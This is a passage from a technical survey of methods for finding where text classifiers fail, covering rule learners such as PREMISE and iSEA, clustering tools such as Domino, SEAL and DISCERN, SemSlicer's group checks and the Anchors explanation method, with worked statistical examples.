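| Cortana | 15 | 2 |
| GRAB (small sets of rules) | 1 | 1 |

A short list of patterns is useful only if the patterns are informative. Most of CLASSY's patterns were single words, and Hedderich and colleagues found nothing meaningful in GRAB's output. For Visual7W, PREMISE's error patterns included "how many", "what" with a form of "color", "on top of", and "hanging" with "on" and "wall". These suggest errors on questions about counting, colours and positions. Since Visual7W gets 46% of all questions wrong, even a pattern with 100% rule precision would have an error rate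 only 2.2 times the base rate.

LXMERT also had the counting pattern, but none for colour or position. Hedderich and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer model handles colour and position better. That's plausible, but the two models answered different sets of questions, so the difference may come partly from the data.

The either-or sets can make a pattern harder to interpret. One pattern combines "what", "does" and exactly one of "say", "like", "think", "know" and "want". Its example, "what does the sign say", suggests a difficulty with reading, but "what does the man want" also matches and requires no reading.

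Patterns in correct answers can also reveal problems. Visual7W was nearly always right when asked who took the photo, because the answer in the dataset was nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions with "clock" and "time", where the usual reference answer was the code for an unknown word. In both cases, Visual7W's accuracy suggests an ability that the questions don't test.

The second case study tested the name-recognition system from earlier on 16,000 sentences with about 23,000 distinct words. PREMISE returned 190 patterns within four hours on an ordinary desktop computer. Anchors, a program that finds rules for individual predictions by changing their input, took several days on a graphics processor and returned 4,100 patterns, many of them long and redundant. The comparison is fair for someone who wants an overview of the errors, though Anchors was designed to explain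 single cases.

Both case studies differ from ordinary text classification. The questions refer to pictures, but PREMISE uses only the words, so it can't detect that a model miscounts mainly in crowded scenes. The name-recognition system labels individual words rather than whole texts. The questions are also short. A film review may contain hundreds of different words, many of which occur together because people use them when writing about films, so a clear pattern like "how many" may be harder to find in reviews.

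### Discovered rules as starting points

Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022) applied their interactive program, *iSEA*, to text classifiers, including one that judges the sentiment of tweets. A condition in a rule can be a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a general property such as length. Phrases preserve some of the word order that PREMISE ignores. A rule has at most two conditions, and neither can be negative, because a condition such as "does not contain blue" rarely suggests what to fix.

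iSEA first trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict the errors and keeps only the words and phrases that the trees use, usually fewer than 500. It then tests these singly and in combination. A rule stays if it covers at least 5% of the texts and its error rate is above the overall rate, and the user sees a p-value or a 95% interval next to it. "Hardly", with a coverage of exactly 5%, would only just qualify. The Bible names in the name-recognition data would need to occur in 800 of the 16,000 sentences. The threshold keeps out many accidents involving rare words, but also any real weakness that affects fewer texts.

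Users can then examine the rules by reading the texts, checking how often a word occurred under each label in the training data, and looking at each word's saliency scores (SHAP values). They can also edit a rule or define their own groups, such as tweets with female pronouns.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained it on government documents, where it was 80% accurate, and tested it on travel writing, where it was 72% accurate. The word most associated with errors was "island", which occurred in only 15 training examples, so unfamiliar subject matter seems the obvious cause.

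The sentences suggested several causes for the errors. In one, the model apparently didn't connect a botanical estate with flowers, and in another it apparently lacked the information that the island of Milos is not in Africa. It also failed on a sentence that required connecting a financial centre with banks, although "financial" occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. The error group was real, but its sentences had little in common besides the word. Yuan and colleagues checked these causes only by reading and counting, without changing any sentences.

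Three language-technology engineers from one company also tried iSEA on the tweets in 45-minute sessions. They spent most of their time reading individual texts. Two liked the discovered rules best, two liked the display of the texts best, and two used words from the rules to build their own groups. One found rules about prepositions hard to interpret. The interviews provide little evidence of how much iSEA improves error analysis, because they involved only three participants and no comparison with another tool. They do suggest that people use learned rules mainly to decide what to read.

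### Conditions beyond single words

Rules about words can miss a weakness that involves many different words. A model might fail on questions about Texas, Kentucky and Maine without any one state appearing often enough to stand out. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, therefore describe each case with meta-features. They look up nouns and verbs in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and add up to four levels of broader categories, so "Texas" also counts as "American state". For questions about pictures, they add a computer-generated caption and a list of the objects that another program detects.

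Their learner, SkopeRules, searches for combinations of these features with a rule precision of at least 60%. It removes the cases that its rules cover and searches the remaining cases again, up to 50 times. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data beforehand and discard any rule whose precision on that tenth is below 60%.

For ViLBERT, another model that answers questions about pictures, 404 rules remained, covering 14.1% of its errors. For RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, 81 rules covered 60.8% of its errors. A high precision threshold left most of ViLBERT's errors without a rule. Gao and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a developer can do more with a few precise rules than with many vague ones.

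Picture features made it possible to learn rules that PREMISE could not have found. ViLBERT was wrong on 90.7% of questions that began with "what time" when the picture contained a clock. Other rules concerned text in the picture and scenes with many objects. Some rules revealed faults in the scoring. When asked where the apple was, ViLBERT answered "table", which was marked wrong because the reference answer was "on desk". Here the rule correctly identifies a group of answers marked as errors, but the error indicator is wrong.

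Broader categories also have drawbacks. One rule for RoBERTa applies to questions with "where" and a "chordate", the zoological group that includes birds. The error rate on these questions was 100%, but the rule's published coverage is consistent with only three cases out of 283. A tenth of the data would probably contain one or none of them, too few to test the rule properly. The rule about American states refers to the correct answer, so a developer can use it to diagnose past errors but not to flag a new question whose answer is unknown.

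The conditions can also be small programs. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses such programs for text generation, where an error is an invalid output, such as code that does not compile. Its method, PALLA, uses a compiler or similar checker to sort a model's outputs into valid and invalid, and groups the invalid ones by type of error. A second language model then writes short functions to recognise each group. PALLA keeps a function only if it catches invalid outputs without rejecting more than a few valid ones.

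One of these functions rejects any TypeScript answer that begins with blank space. Valid code can begin that way, so this would be a bad general rule, but it worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, because when that model started an answer with blank space, it almost always left the rest empty. Functions were often less effective on models other than the one they were learned from. In MLIR, a language used by compilers, functions learned from a model caught 69.4% of its invalid outputs on average, compared with 24.4% for functions learned from other models. For summaries that leaked private data, the figures were much closer (83.4% and 68.1%), since leaked names look alike whichever model writes them. If classifiers behave similarly, a list of error rules may go out of date when a developer replaces the model.

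### Chance findings

Searching thousands of words produces false alarms. If none of the 23,000 words in the name-recognition data were related to the errors, up to 230 would still pass a test at p below 0.01. The actual number would be lower because many words are too rare to reach that level, but PREMISE reported only 190 patterns in total. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct Fisher's test for the number of patterns tested, but say that the test only filters candidates, which must then also shorten the description.

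For single words this is a good reply. If the classifier's errors were unrelated to a word, the probability of its exact split between errors and correct texts would be

C(n₁, k₁) × C(n₂, k₂) / C(n, k),

and the saving in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability. The 62.8 bits for "hardly" correspond to a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁹. To repay a price of 31 bits, a split must have a probability below about 1 in 2 billion, so even a search through 10,000 words is unlikely to produce one by accident. The price also rises with the size of the vocabulary. This works much like the Bonferroni correction, which divides the required p-value by the number of tests. For 23,000 words, it would lower 0.01 to about 0.0000004.

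The reply is weaker for common phrases. Suppose "special effects" occurs in 50 reviews and 11 of them are errors, instead of the expected 5. The p-value is about 0.008, so the phrase passes Fisher's test. It also easily passes the length test, because encoding two words together saves many bits regardless of the labels. Only the uncorrected Fisher's test then protects against a chance finding. In the experiments with real sentences and 12 planted patterns, an F1 above 0.92 allows at most about two false patterns, so the problem was small there. But that vocabulary had only 6,000 words, and the larger name-recognition data may have produced more false patterns.

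The safest remedy is to test the selected rules on new data. Gao and colleagues do this, but they test on only a tenth of the data, which is too little for their rarest rules. iSEA searches for rules and computes p-values on the same texts, so its p-values are too low and the error rates it reports for the rules are too high.

### Overlap and redundancy

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) questions whether learned rules are as easy to understand as they look. The researchers used logical solvers to look for two kinds of fault in rule sets produced by popular programs. The first is a negative overlap, where an input can meet the conditions of two rules that predict different things. The second is a redundant condition, which can be removed without changing which inputs the rules for each prediction cover.

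In rule sets from the Orange program, about half of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped. For Boomer, the share was 99%, as expected, since Boomer is designed to combine the votes of many rules. Wholly redundant rules were uncommon in Orange's sets and more frequent in Boomer's. Redundant conditions were mainly a problem in decision trees. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that the solvers finished checking contained such conditions. On average, about a third of a tree's conditions were redundant because other rules already covered the same cases.

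Unlike these rule sets, which predicted outcomes from tables of data, error rules for text can't contradict each other if every rule describes where the classifier tends to be wrong. PREMISE also returns patterns for correct predictions, but these don't contradict the error patterns, because each pattern describes a frequency and both frequencies can be accurate. Suppose the classifier mislabels 60% of reviews with "hardly" and 4% of reviews with "masterpiece". Neither figure gives the error rate for "hardly a masterpiece", which the analyst has to count separately.

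Redundant conditions are more likely to mislead. Suppose a learned rule covers the 28 reviews that contain both "hardly" and "plot", and the classifier mislabels 18 of them, or 64%. The error rate for "hardly" alone is 60%, so "plot" adds almost nothing, but a developer will probably wonder why reviews that mention plots are difficult. Removing each condition in turn and recalculating the rule's precision quickly reveals the redundancy.

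Overlap can also make a list of rules seem to cover more errors than it does. Two rules that account for 30 and 25 errors may together account for anywhere from 30 to 55, and ten rules with an error recall of 10% each may together account for anywhere from 10% to 100% of the errors. To measure the list's total coverage, the analyst has to count each error once instead of adding up the error recalls.

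## Error groups found by clustering and described in natural language

Learned rules work best when the texts that a classifier gets wrong have words or other ready-made features in common. Some groups don't. In one restaurant review, a customer dreads the queue and then has a lovely evening. In another, someone who has heard bad things about the chef is pleasantly surprised. The reviews follow the same pattern but may share no telling word. Clustering methods therefore look for texts with similar meanings, in four steps:

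1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the texts into groups with nearby vectors.
3. The program calculates the classifier's error rate in each cluster and keeps the clusters where it is high.
4. A language model reads the members of each remaining cluster and writes a phrase or sentence about what they share.

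Clustering doesn't require anyone to choose words or properties in advance. But a cluster, unlike a learned rule, doesn't include a condition that a person can check in a new text. The description added afterwards provides such a condition, though it may not fit the texts the classifier gets wrong.

### From images to text

The approach comes from image recognition, where there are no words to search for. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that are meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. Such models often fail on patients without drains, and hospital records may not note who has one.

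Domino, their program, places images and phrases in the same vector space. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups and searches for the groups that make the data most probable. If zᵢ is the vector of image i, yᵢ its reference label, f(xᵢ) the model's prediction and Sⱼ membership in group j, Domino maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(f(xᵢ) | Sⱼ)^γ.

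The number γ sets how much weight Domino gives to labels and predictions relative to image content. At γ = 0, Domino groups images only by content. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of error, such as pictures of empty sky in which the model detects a bird. To describe a group, Domino averages its image vectors, subtracts the average vector for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the result.

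Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known error group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually went with the label, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The main measure was the share of a discovered group's ten top-ranked members that belonged to the known group, so a method can get a perfect score and still miss most of the known group.

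The choice of vectors affects which kinds of failure clustering can reveal. On natural images, Domino scored nearly 15 points lower with vectors from inside the model under test than with vectors from separately trained models. The gap was much smaller when the error group came from a correlation in the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest this is because a model that relies on a feature probably also represents it internally.

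*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text classification. The tool starts from the texts with the highest loss, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the reference label. At its usual cut-off of 2%, it would keep 500 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews and divide them into about 16 clusters. It clusters the texts using vectors from the classifier's final layer, then uses GPT-3 to write a short label for each cluster. Clusters of more than 25 texts tended to get uninformative labels such as "movies reviews", so SEAL splits them further.

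Rajani and colleagues then measured accuracy on all evaluation texts that matched a label, including those the classifier got right.

| Group label | Texts | Accuracy | Accuracy on whole dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews: movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 86% |
| Film reviews: foreign films | 262 | 80% | 86% |
| Film reviews: mystery movies | 72 | 75% | 86% |
| Yelp reviews: clubs | 574 | 90% | 95% |
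| Yelp reviews: waterfront businesses | 11 | 72% | 95% |

The group in the last row has only three errors. If the classifier got 5% of all reviews wrong at random, about 1.5% of groups of 11 would have three or more errors, and a search that starts from the worst texts tends to find such groups. The "Bill" group has about 135 errors where 90 would be normal, and it is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. But its label doesn't explain why those reviews would be difficult.

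Other group labels pointed to faults in the data. SEAL produced groups called "trashy movies" and "terrible food" whose examples had positive reference labels. Rajani and colleagues inspected them and found that many of the reference labels were wrong and the classifier was right.

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark for comparing such methods on text and a new method, Edisa. Like Domino, Edisa is a mixture model, but it also accounts for how wrong a prediction is. If a classifier gives a positive review a 10% probability of being positive, the distance from the correct answer is 0.9, and at 45% it is 0.55. Edisa can therefore separate confident mistakes from near misses.

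In one test, the methods flagged texts in new data that the classifier was expected to get wrong. For BERT, averaged over nine datasets, 63% of the texts Edisa flagged were errors, compared with 51% for Domino. Flagging the texts on which BERT was least confident also gave 51%. The clusters were thus only partly responsible for Edisa's success. On QNLI, a dataset of questions and sentences that may answer them, Edisa's hit rate was 60% with the text vectors, which represent what the texts are about, and 58% without them.

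To explain a group, Hua and colleagues checked it for 38 features, such as length, negation, comparisons and the people mentioned. They counted a feature if it was more common inside the group than outside and the difference had p below 0.05 in a permutation test, which compares it with the differences from random regroupings. With 38 features, one or two per group would pass by chance.

Edisa was also tested on misclassified texts that shared a known feature, mixed with an equal number of randomly chosen texts. Its error groups recovered 59% of the texts with the feature, but only 19% of the texts in those groups were ones it should have found. The 19% is puzzling because picking texts at random from an even mixture should give about 50%. It is no evidence that the clusters match the features cleanly.

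### How DISCERN writes a description

In *SEAL*, a language model names a cluster after reading only its members, so the label may be accurate but also apply to half the dataset. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) adds a second language model to check whether the label also fits examples outside the cluster.

DISCERN divides the validation texts by reference label and clusters the texts within each label. It uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with every text in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. The clusters usually contain 10 to 60 texts. DISCERN keeps those in which the classifier's error rate is higher than its overall error rate.

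An explainer model, GPT-3.5, then receives texts from one cluster along with their reference label. It is instructed to identify the type of text, the topic and any other shared features, and then to write a one-line description that fits only these texts.

The evaluator, a different model called Mixtral, receives the description and one text at a time and outputs yes or no for whether the text fits. It checks the texts in the cluster and other texts with the same reference label. The description passes if it fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside. Otherwise, the explainer receives a list of which texts fit inside and outside the cluster, and generates an explanation of why the description failed and a new description. DISCERN allows at most five rounds.

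One of its clusters came from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by subject. Menon and Srivastava print three examples from the cluster, all labeled "Sci/Tech". In one, a judge strikes down a Pennsylvania law that let the state force internet providers to block child pornography sites. In another, the US communications regulator claims authority over internet telephony. In the third, cable companies oppose cities that are trying to build their own broadband networks.

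The explainer's first description was that Sci/Tech articles "discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". The final version was that legal and regulatory issues in those sectors "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider the mention of debate more precise. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing to a human reader, so they should apply to nearly the same articles. If the final version passed and the first did not, the difference may reflect how Mixtral processes a word more than any property of the news.

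In a second example, the description fits its cluster only loosely. The cluster comes from TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. It includes "What happened on January 15, 1969?", a question about which novel introduced James Bond, and "What does the Peugeot company manufacture?". DISCERN describes the cluster as specific "historical and entertainment-related queries" about individual entities or events, but the Peugeot question is about neither history nor entertainment. An 80% threshold allows such exceptions. However, these questions may share the kind of answer they ask for, which the description hardly captures.

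The results also depend on the evaluator's judgements. Menon and Srivastava chose Mixtral as the evaluator because, among the open models they tried, its answers matched GPT-4's most closely on texts from ten clusters. They used GPT-4's answers as a stand-in for human ones, so the comparison doesn't directly show how often people would agree with Mixtral.

### What the classifier contributes

DISCERN clusters texts using their reference labels and embeddings from a model unrelated to the classifier. The explainer's input includes texts and a label but not the classifier's predictions, so it doesn't show which texts in the cluster the classifier got wrong. The classifier affects the procedure only through its error rate on each cluster, which determines whether the cluster gets a description.

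Two classifiers could both fail on the internet-regulation articles for different reasons. One might associate "judge" and "ruling" with world news, while the other might respond to company names and label the articles as business. DISCERN would cluster the same texts and could write the same description for both classifiers. From that description, we would learn that each classifier often makes errors on this kind of article, but not why.

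The 80% threshold can even rule out an accurate description of the errors. If the classifier got 20 of the 40 articles in a cluster wrong, and only those 20 mentioned a court, "articles that mention a court" would separate the errors from the correct cases perfectly. But it would fit only half of the cluster, so DISCERN would reject it in favour of a description that also covers correctly classified articles.

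Another weakness is that DISCERN describes any cluster with an above-average error rate, even if the excess could be due to chance. The AG News classifier, trained on just 1,500 articles, had an error rate of about 24%. If its errors were scattered at random, a cluster of ten articles would still have a 44% chance of containing three or more, enough to put it above the average. In the other two datasets, DISCERN did find places where the classifier was unusually bad. The median error rate in the problem clusters was 100% for TREC and 73% for tweets about Covid, compared with overall error rates of about 42% and 52%. Requiring a minimum number of errors or a significance test would help to exclude chance clusters.

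Domino, SEAL and Edisa cluster the model's predictions, losses or internal vectors, which can bring together texts that the model treats alike. The phrase describing each group still comes from a person, a list or a language model. It describes a property the texts share, but the model may be responding to a different one.

### The group found and the group named

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) argue in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that a classifier may do badly on a cluster without doing badly on the full set of texts that fit the cluster's description. The cluster is then an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of those texts.

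The following numbers are invented, but the error rate is close to that of DISCERN's AG News classifier. The classifier mislabels 90 of the 375 Sci/Tech articles in a validation set (24%). A cluster of 40 articles about internet regulation contains 20 of these errors, a rate of 50%. The cluster's description fits 36 of its 40 articles (90%), including 18 of the errors, and 60 of the 335 articles outside the cluster (18%), so the description passes DISCERN's test.

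The description now applies to 96 articles, most of them outside the cluster. The classifier's performance on the whole group depends on the 60 articles that nobody looked at.

| Errors among the 60 outside articles | Errors among all 96 | Error rate on the whole group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 24 | 25% |
| 12 | 30 | 31% |
| 30 | 48 | 50% |

In the top row, the classifier does about as badly on articles about internet regulation as on Sci/Tech articles in general. Something other than that topic may well make the 40 clustered articles difficult, so a developer who collected more articles about internet regulation would probably waste money. In the bottom row, the description is right, but the cluster contained fewer than half of the errors that the description covers. DISCERN's two thresholds are the same in all three rows because they measure how well a sentence matches a cluster, not how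 often the classifier fails on texts that match the sentence.

Johnson and colleagues expect the problem to be common, because the programs look for groups with many errors. If a model gets some pictures of broccoli on pizza right and others wrong, the objective of a method like Domino favours grouping the errors together. Someone who sees only that group will conclude that the model can't recognise broccoli on pizza.

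Their experiment tested this with an image model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students saw groups from Domino, groups from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and random samples of errors, without knowing which was which. For each group, they looked at 20 pictures and wrote a hypothesis about where the model did badly. The researchers then searched for up to 40 pictures that fitted each hypothesis and counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that object.

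Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching pictures to test, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino's clusters, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Johnson and colleagues found no relation between how well a description fitted its cluster and whether the hypothesis was correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot together, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures. This is a problem for any method that refines a description until it fits the cluster. The three students who saw the same group also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

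The study was small and used images, and it set a strict standard by requiring a 20-point drop in accuracy. A hypothesis about a group 15 points below average would count as wrong, though a developer might find it useful. The logical point still applies to text. Menon and Srivastava provide some indirect evidence on how reliable DISCERN's descriptions are. They ranked texts by how close their vectors were to a description, and the classifier got the closest texts wrong more often than randomly chosen ones. It did even worse on the texts about which it was most uncertain. The descriptions therefore predicted errors outside the original clusters to some extent, but less well than the classifier's own uncertainty did.

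### Testing every text that fits

The obvious remedy is to find all the texts that fit a description and calculate the error rate on them. A computer can instantly find the texts that contain a given word, but someone has to read the dataset to find those that fit a description such as "articles about internet regulation". Keyword searches are a poor substitute for this reading. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched for hotel reviews about location. They found 6% of them by searching for the word "location", and 65% with a longer search pattern that they wrote after reading nearly a third of the relevant reviews.

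The program SemSlicer uses language models to find the texts in a dataset that match a user's criterion, such as "Muslim". It first turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question about a text. It then picks eight varied examples from the dataset, and GPT-4, a strong model, answers the question for each. Flan-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, uses these examples as a guide to answer the question for every text in the dataset. For 6,000 online comments, this took about 15 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

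Once every text has an answer, an analyst can calculate a description's coverage, rule precision and error recall, as with the rule about "hardly". The last two columns of the table in the invented example above would then no longer be guesses.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known, in four datasets of reviews, hate speech and toxic comments. The automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6% for deciding which texts belonged to a group. This rose to 75.9% when a person helped write the questions. Scores varied widely between groups, and the automatic version scored only 42.5% for comments that mention women.

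Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were probably correct. Its developers read 40 comments that it had included in four of its least precise groups but that the original annotators had left out. They thought that 24 of these did belong, though they were judging their own tool. For example, a comment with the word "scripture" arguably concerns Christians.

A group may still be good enough to detect a weakness even if some of its texts don't belong there. If a classifier gets 40% of a group wrong and 10% of other texts, and only 70% of the texts that SemSlicer selects belong to the group, the measured error rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. This is lower than the group's true error rate but still well above 10%. The classifiers actually did significantly worse on seven of the 26 groups than on the whole dataset, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups were accurate enough to detect all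 seven weaknesses.

SemSlicer also produced one false alarm, in a set of test sentences for hate speech detection. The classifier was 70.6% accurate on sentences about gay people, slightly better than its overall 69.4%. On the sentences that SemSlicer selected as being about gay people, its accuracy was 63.8%, significantly below the overall figure. The calculation above assumes that SemSlicer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Here they were evidently related, because the wrongly included or omitted sentences changed the result.

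A full-group test also exposes vague descriptions. In a case study, a researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher had wanted texts about gender-related power imbalances, and a second run with a new criterion gave a more useful group. Someone who reads only the description may not notice that it fails to express the intended meaning.

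Yang and colleagues present SemSlicer as a way to check hypotheses that people or clustering programs propose. Proposing and checking work well together if they use different data. An analyst could run DISCERN on one half of the validation set, have a model apply DISCERN's descriptions to the other half, and discard any description whose matching examples do not have a raised error rate.

### People as judges of membership

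People can also help decide which texts belong together by judging only the most informative cases. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5's wrong answer that Montreal is further north than London. The model may associate cold cities with the north. A program could search for a similar error, such as GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. A person then judges whether it is the same kind of mistake, and the program uses that judgment to choose the next case for review.

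The experiments used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. The program represented each comment by internal vectors from the language model Llama-3.1-8B and trained a small classifier to predict whether a comment belonged to a group. Asking about the comments on which the classifier was least certain worked better than asking about random ones. A few hundred answers were enough to recognise groups such as comments that mention women or Christians. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree", were harder to recognise, probably because their comments share few words. For "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available answers.

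That accuracy is difficult to judge without knowing how many comments belong to the group. If 15% did, a program that excluded every comment would be 85% accurate. Zhang and colleagues also used groups already defined in the dataset, and measured how well the program recognised their members. They give no error rates for a toxicity classifier on these groups. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can define a group by giving only a few answers, but it doesn't test whether the method discovers unknown weaknesses.

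ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas, from 2026, use an analyst model to label each error separately, rather than clustering texts, and then build a taxonomy from the labels. This avoids the problem of an explainer that isn't told which texts are errors. But each category's share of the errors, like the shares in a hand count of 50 mistakes, doesn't show how often the model fails on that kind of text. The labels also depend on how the analyst model interprets each case, so they need to be compared with human judgements before anyone relies on the percentages.

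*The Architecture of Errors* distinguishes between observed failures, the categories an analyst chooses for them, and the underlying failure modes. In the reviews with "hardly", the observed failures are the 30 reviews that the classifier labeled wrongly. An analyst might group them under "negation" or divide them into "understatement" and "sarcasm", but the failures would stay the same. The failure mode might be that the classifier ignores negation or uses a learned shortcut. A language model can produce either set of categories from the texts alone, but to find out how the classifier handles "hardly", an analyst has to run the classifier on reviews in which that word has been changed.

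## Rules found by changing the input of a single prediction

The rules and descriptions so far are about errors, such as the rule that if a review contains "hardly", the classifier probably mislabels it. Another kind of rule describes which label the classifier gives when a text contains certain words, whether or not it matches the reference label. To find such a rule, a program takes one text, changes some of its words and runs the classifier on each altered version. This shows how the output responds when a word changes, which a table of existing reviews can't show.

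### What an anchor claims

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a set of words in a text that is enough to keep a model's prediction the same. Their neural sentiment classifier labelled "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor was "not" and "bad". As long as both words stay, the classifier almost always outputs positive, even when the other words in the sentence change.

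Let x be the text, A a set of its words, and z a randomly altered version of x that still contains A. The precision of A is

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)),

the probability that the altered text gets the same label as the original. A is an anchor if prec(A) is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. This is like rule precision, except that it refers to altered copies of x and not to real texts in a dataset. The coverage of A is the probability that an altered version still contains A when the program is free to change any word. Of the sets that reach the threshold, the program, also called Anchors, tries to return the one with the highest coverage, which is usually a short one.

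In the 2018 paper, Anchors alters a text by replacing words outside A with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The search then works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every altered version.
2. It adds each word of the text in turn, which gives a list of candidates.
3. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the classifier on altered texts, and spends most of the runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart.
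4. It keeps the ten best candidates and adds another word to each, until it can't find an anchor with higher coverage.

The search always finds a rule, because a rule that keeps every word leaves nothing to change and so has a precision of 100%. But such a rule gives no information about the model's predictions on other texts.

### A misclassified sentence worked by hand

The invented review "Hardly a masterpiece, despite a brilliant cast" has a negative reference label, but the classifier labels it positive. Suppose the classifier adds 2 points for "masterpiece" and 1 for "brilliant", subtracts 2 for "hardly", ignores all other words, and outputs positive if the total is above zero. The total here is 1, though an analyst would see only the outputs, not the points. To keep the arithmetic simple, we alter the review by blanking each word outside A with a probability of one half.

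If A contains only "masterpiece", there are four equally likely cases. Blanking the other words makes no difference.

| Altered version | Points | Output |
|---|---:|---|
| Hardly a masterpiece, despite a brilliant cast | 1 | Positive |
| ___ a masterpiece, despite a brilliant cast | 3 | Positive |
| Hardly a masterpiece, despite a ___ cast | 0 | Negative |
| ___ a masterpiece, despite a ___ cast | 2 | Positive |

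The precision of "masterpiece" is therefore 75%. It is also 75% for "brilliant", 25% for "hardly" and 50% for each of the other words. No single word reaches 95%, so the search tries pairs. When "masterpiece" and "brilliant" are both kept, the total is at least 1, so the output is always positive. This pair is the anchor, and its coverage is 25% because both words remain in a quarter of the altered versions.

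Two words of praise are enough to produce the wrong label, even with "hardly" in the sentence. The last two rows of the table differ only in that word and have different outputs, so the classifier doesn't ignore it. "Hardly" is missing from the anchor because it pushes the output away from the wrong label.

The anchor may also fail on other reviews. "Neither brilliant nor a masterpiece, just boring" contains both anchor words, but if "boring" subtracts 4 points, the classifier labels the sentence negative. Blanking words in the original sentence could not have revealed this failure.

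### What an idealised version returns

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) examines which words Anchors returns when we already know how the classifier works. It studies the official program's default setting, which differs from the 2018 description. This setting replaces each word outside A, with a probability of one half, by a placeholder for an unknown word. The paper also swaps the approximate search for an exhaustive one, which picks the shortest set of words with a precision of at least 95% and, if several are equally short, the most precise. The classifiers studied use only weighted word counts, so replacing a word with the placeholder has the same effect as deleting it.

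The real program sometimes returns a word that the classifier ignores, which the ideal search never does. In 100 runs on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the approximate search is responsible.

One of their simple classifiers outputs positive exactly when a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor consists of these two words, as it should. But suppose that "very" occurs m times. If A contains only "good", each "very" survives with a probability of one half, and at least one survives with probability

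1 − 1/2ᵐ.

This is also the precision of "good" on its own. It is 93.8% for m = 4, just below the threshold, and 96.9% for m = 5. With five or more copies of "very", "good" alone is therefore an anchor, and the search selects it because it is shorter. The real program mostly did the same. The classifier still requires "very", so "good" meets the definition of an anchor but would mislead someone who applied it to a review without "very". Few sentences contain the same word five times, but long reviews often do.

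An anchor can also omit a second reason for a prediction. If a classifier outputs positive whenever a review contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad", the ideal search returns only "good" for a review that contains all three words.

For linear classifiers, which add up a contribution from each word as in the worked example, the score is

λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼ vⱼ mⱼ, with vⱼ = ln((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1.

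Here λ₀ is a constant, λⱼ is the learned weight of word j, and mⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the text. vⱼ is the word's inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that occur in fewer documents. N is the number of documents in the collection, and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with an approximation that improves for texts with many different words, the ideal search adds words in decreasing order of λⱼvⱼ until the precision reaches 95%, and never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

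In a collection of 1,000 reviews, v is about 7.2 for a word found in one review and 1.7 for a word found in 500. The rare word with a weight of 1 would therefore rank above the common word with a weight of 4 (7.2 against 6.8). An anchor that names an obscure word ahead of an obvious one reflects how this classifier works, though it may look like a mistake. The ranking doesn't depend on how often a word occurs in the text, although a word that occurs three times contributes three times as much to the score.

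### From linear classifiers to neural ones

Lopardo and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks. They argue that a network behaves almost like a linear classifier near a given text, so they replaced λⱼ with the rate at which the network's score changes with word j's input value. They measured the overlap between the words this ranking predicts and those the official program returned, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets).

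| Classifier and predictions | Restaurant reviews | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews |
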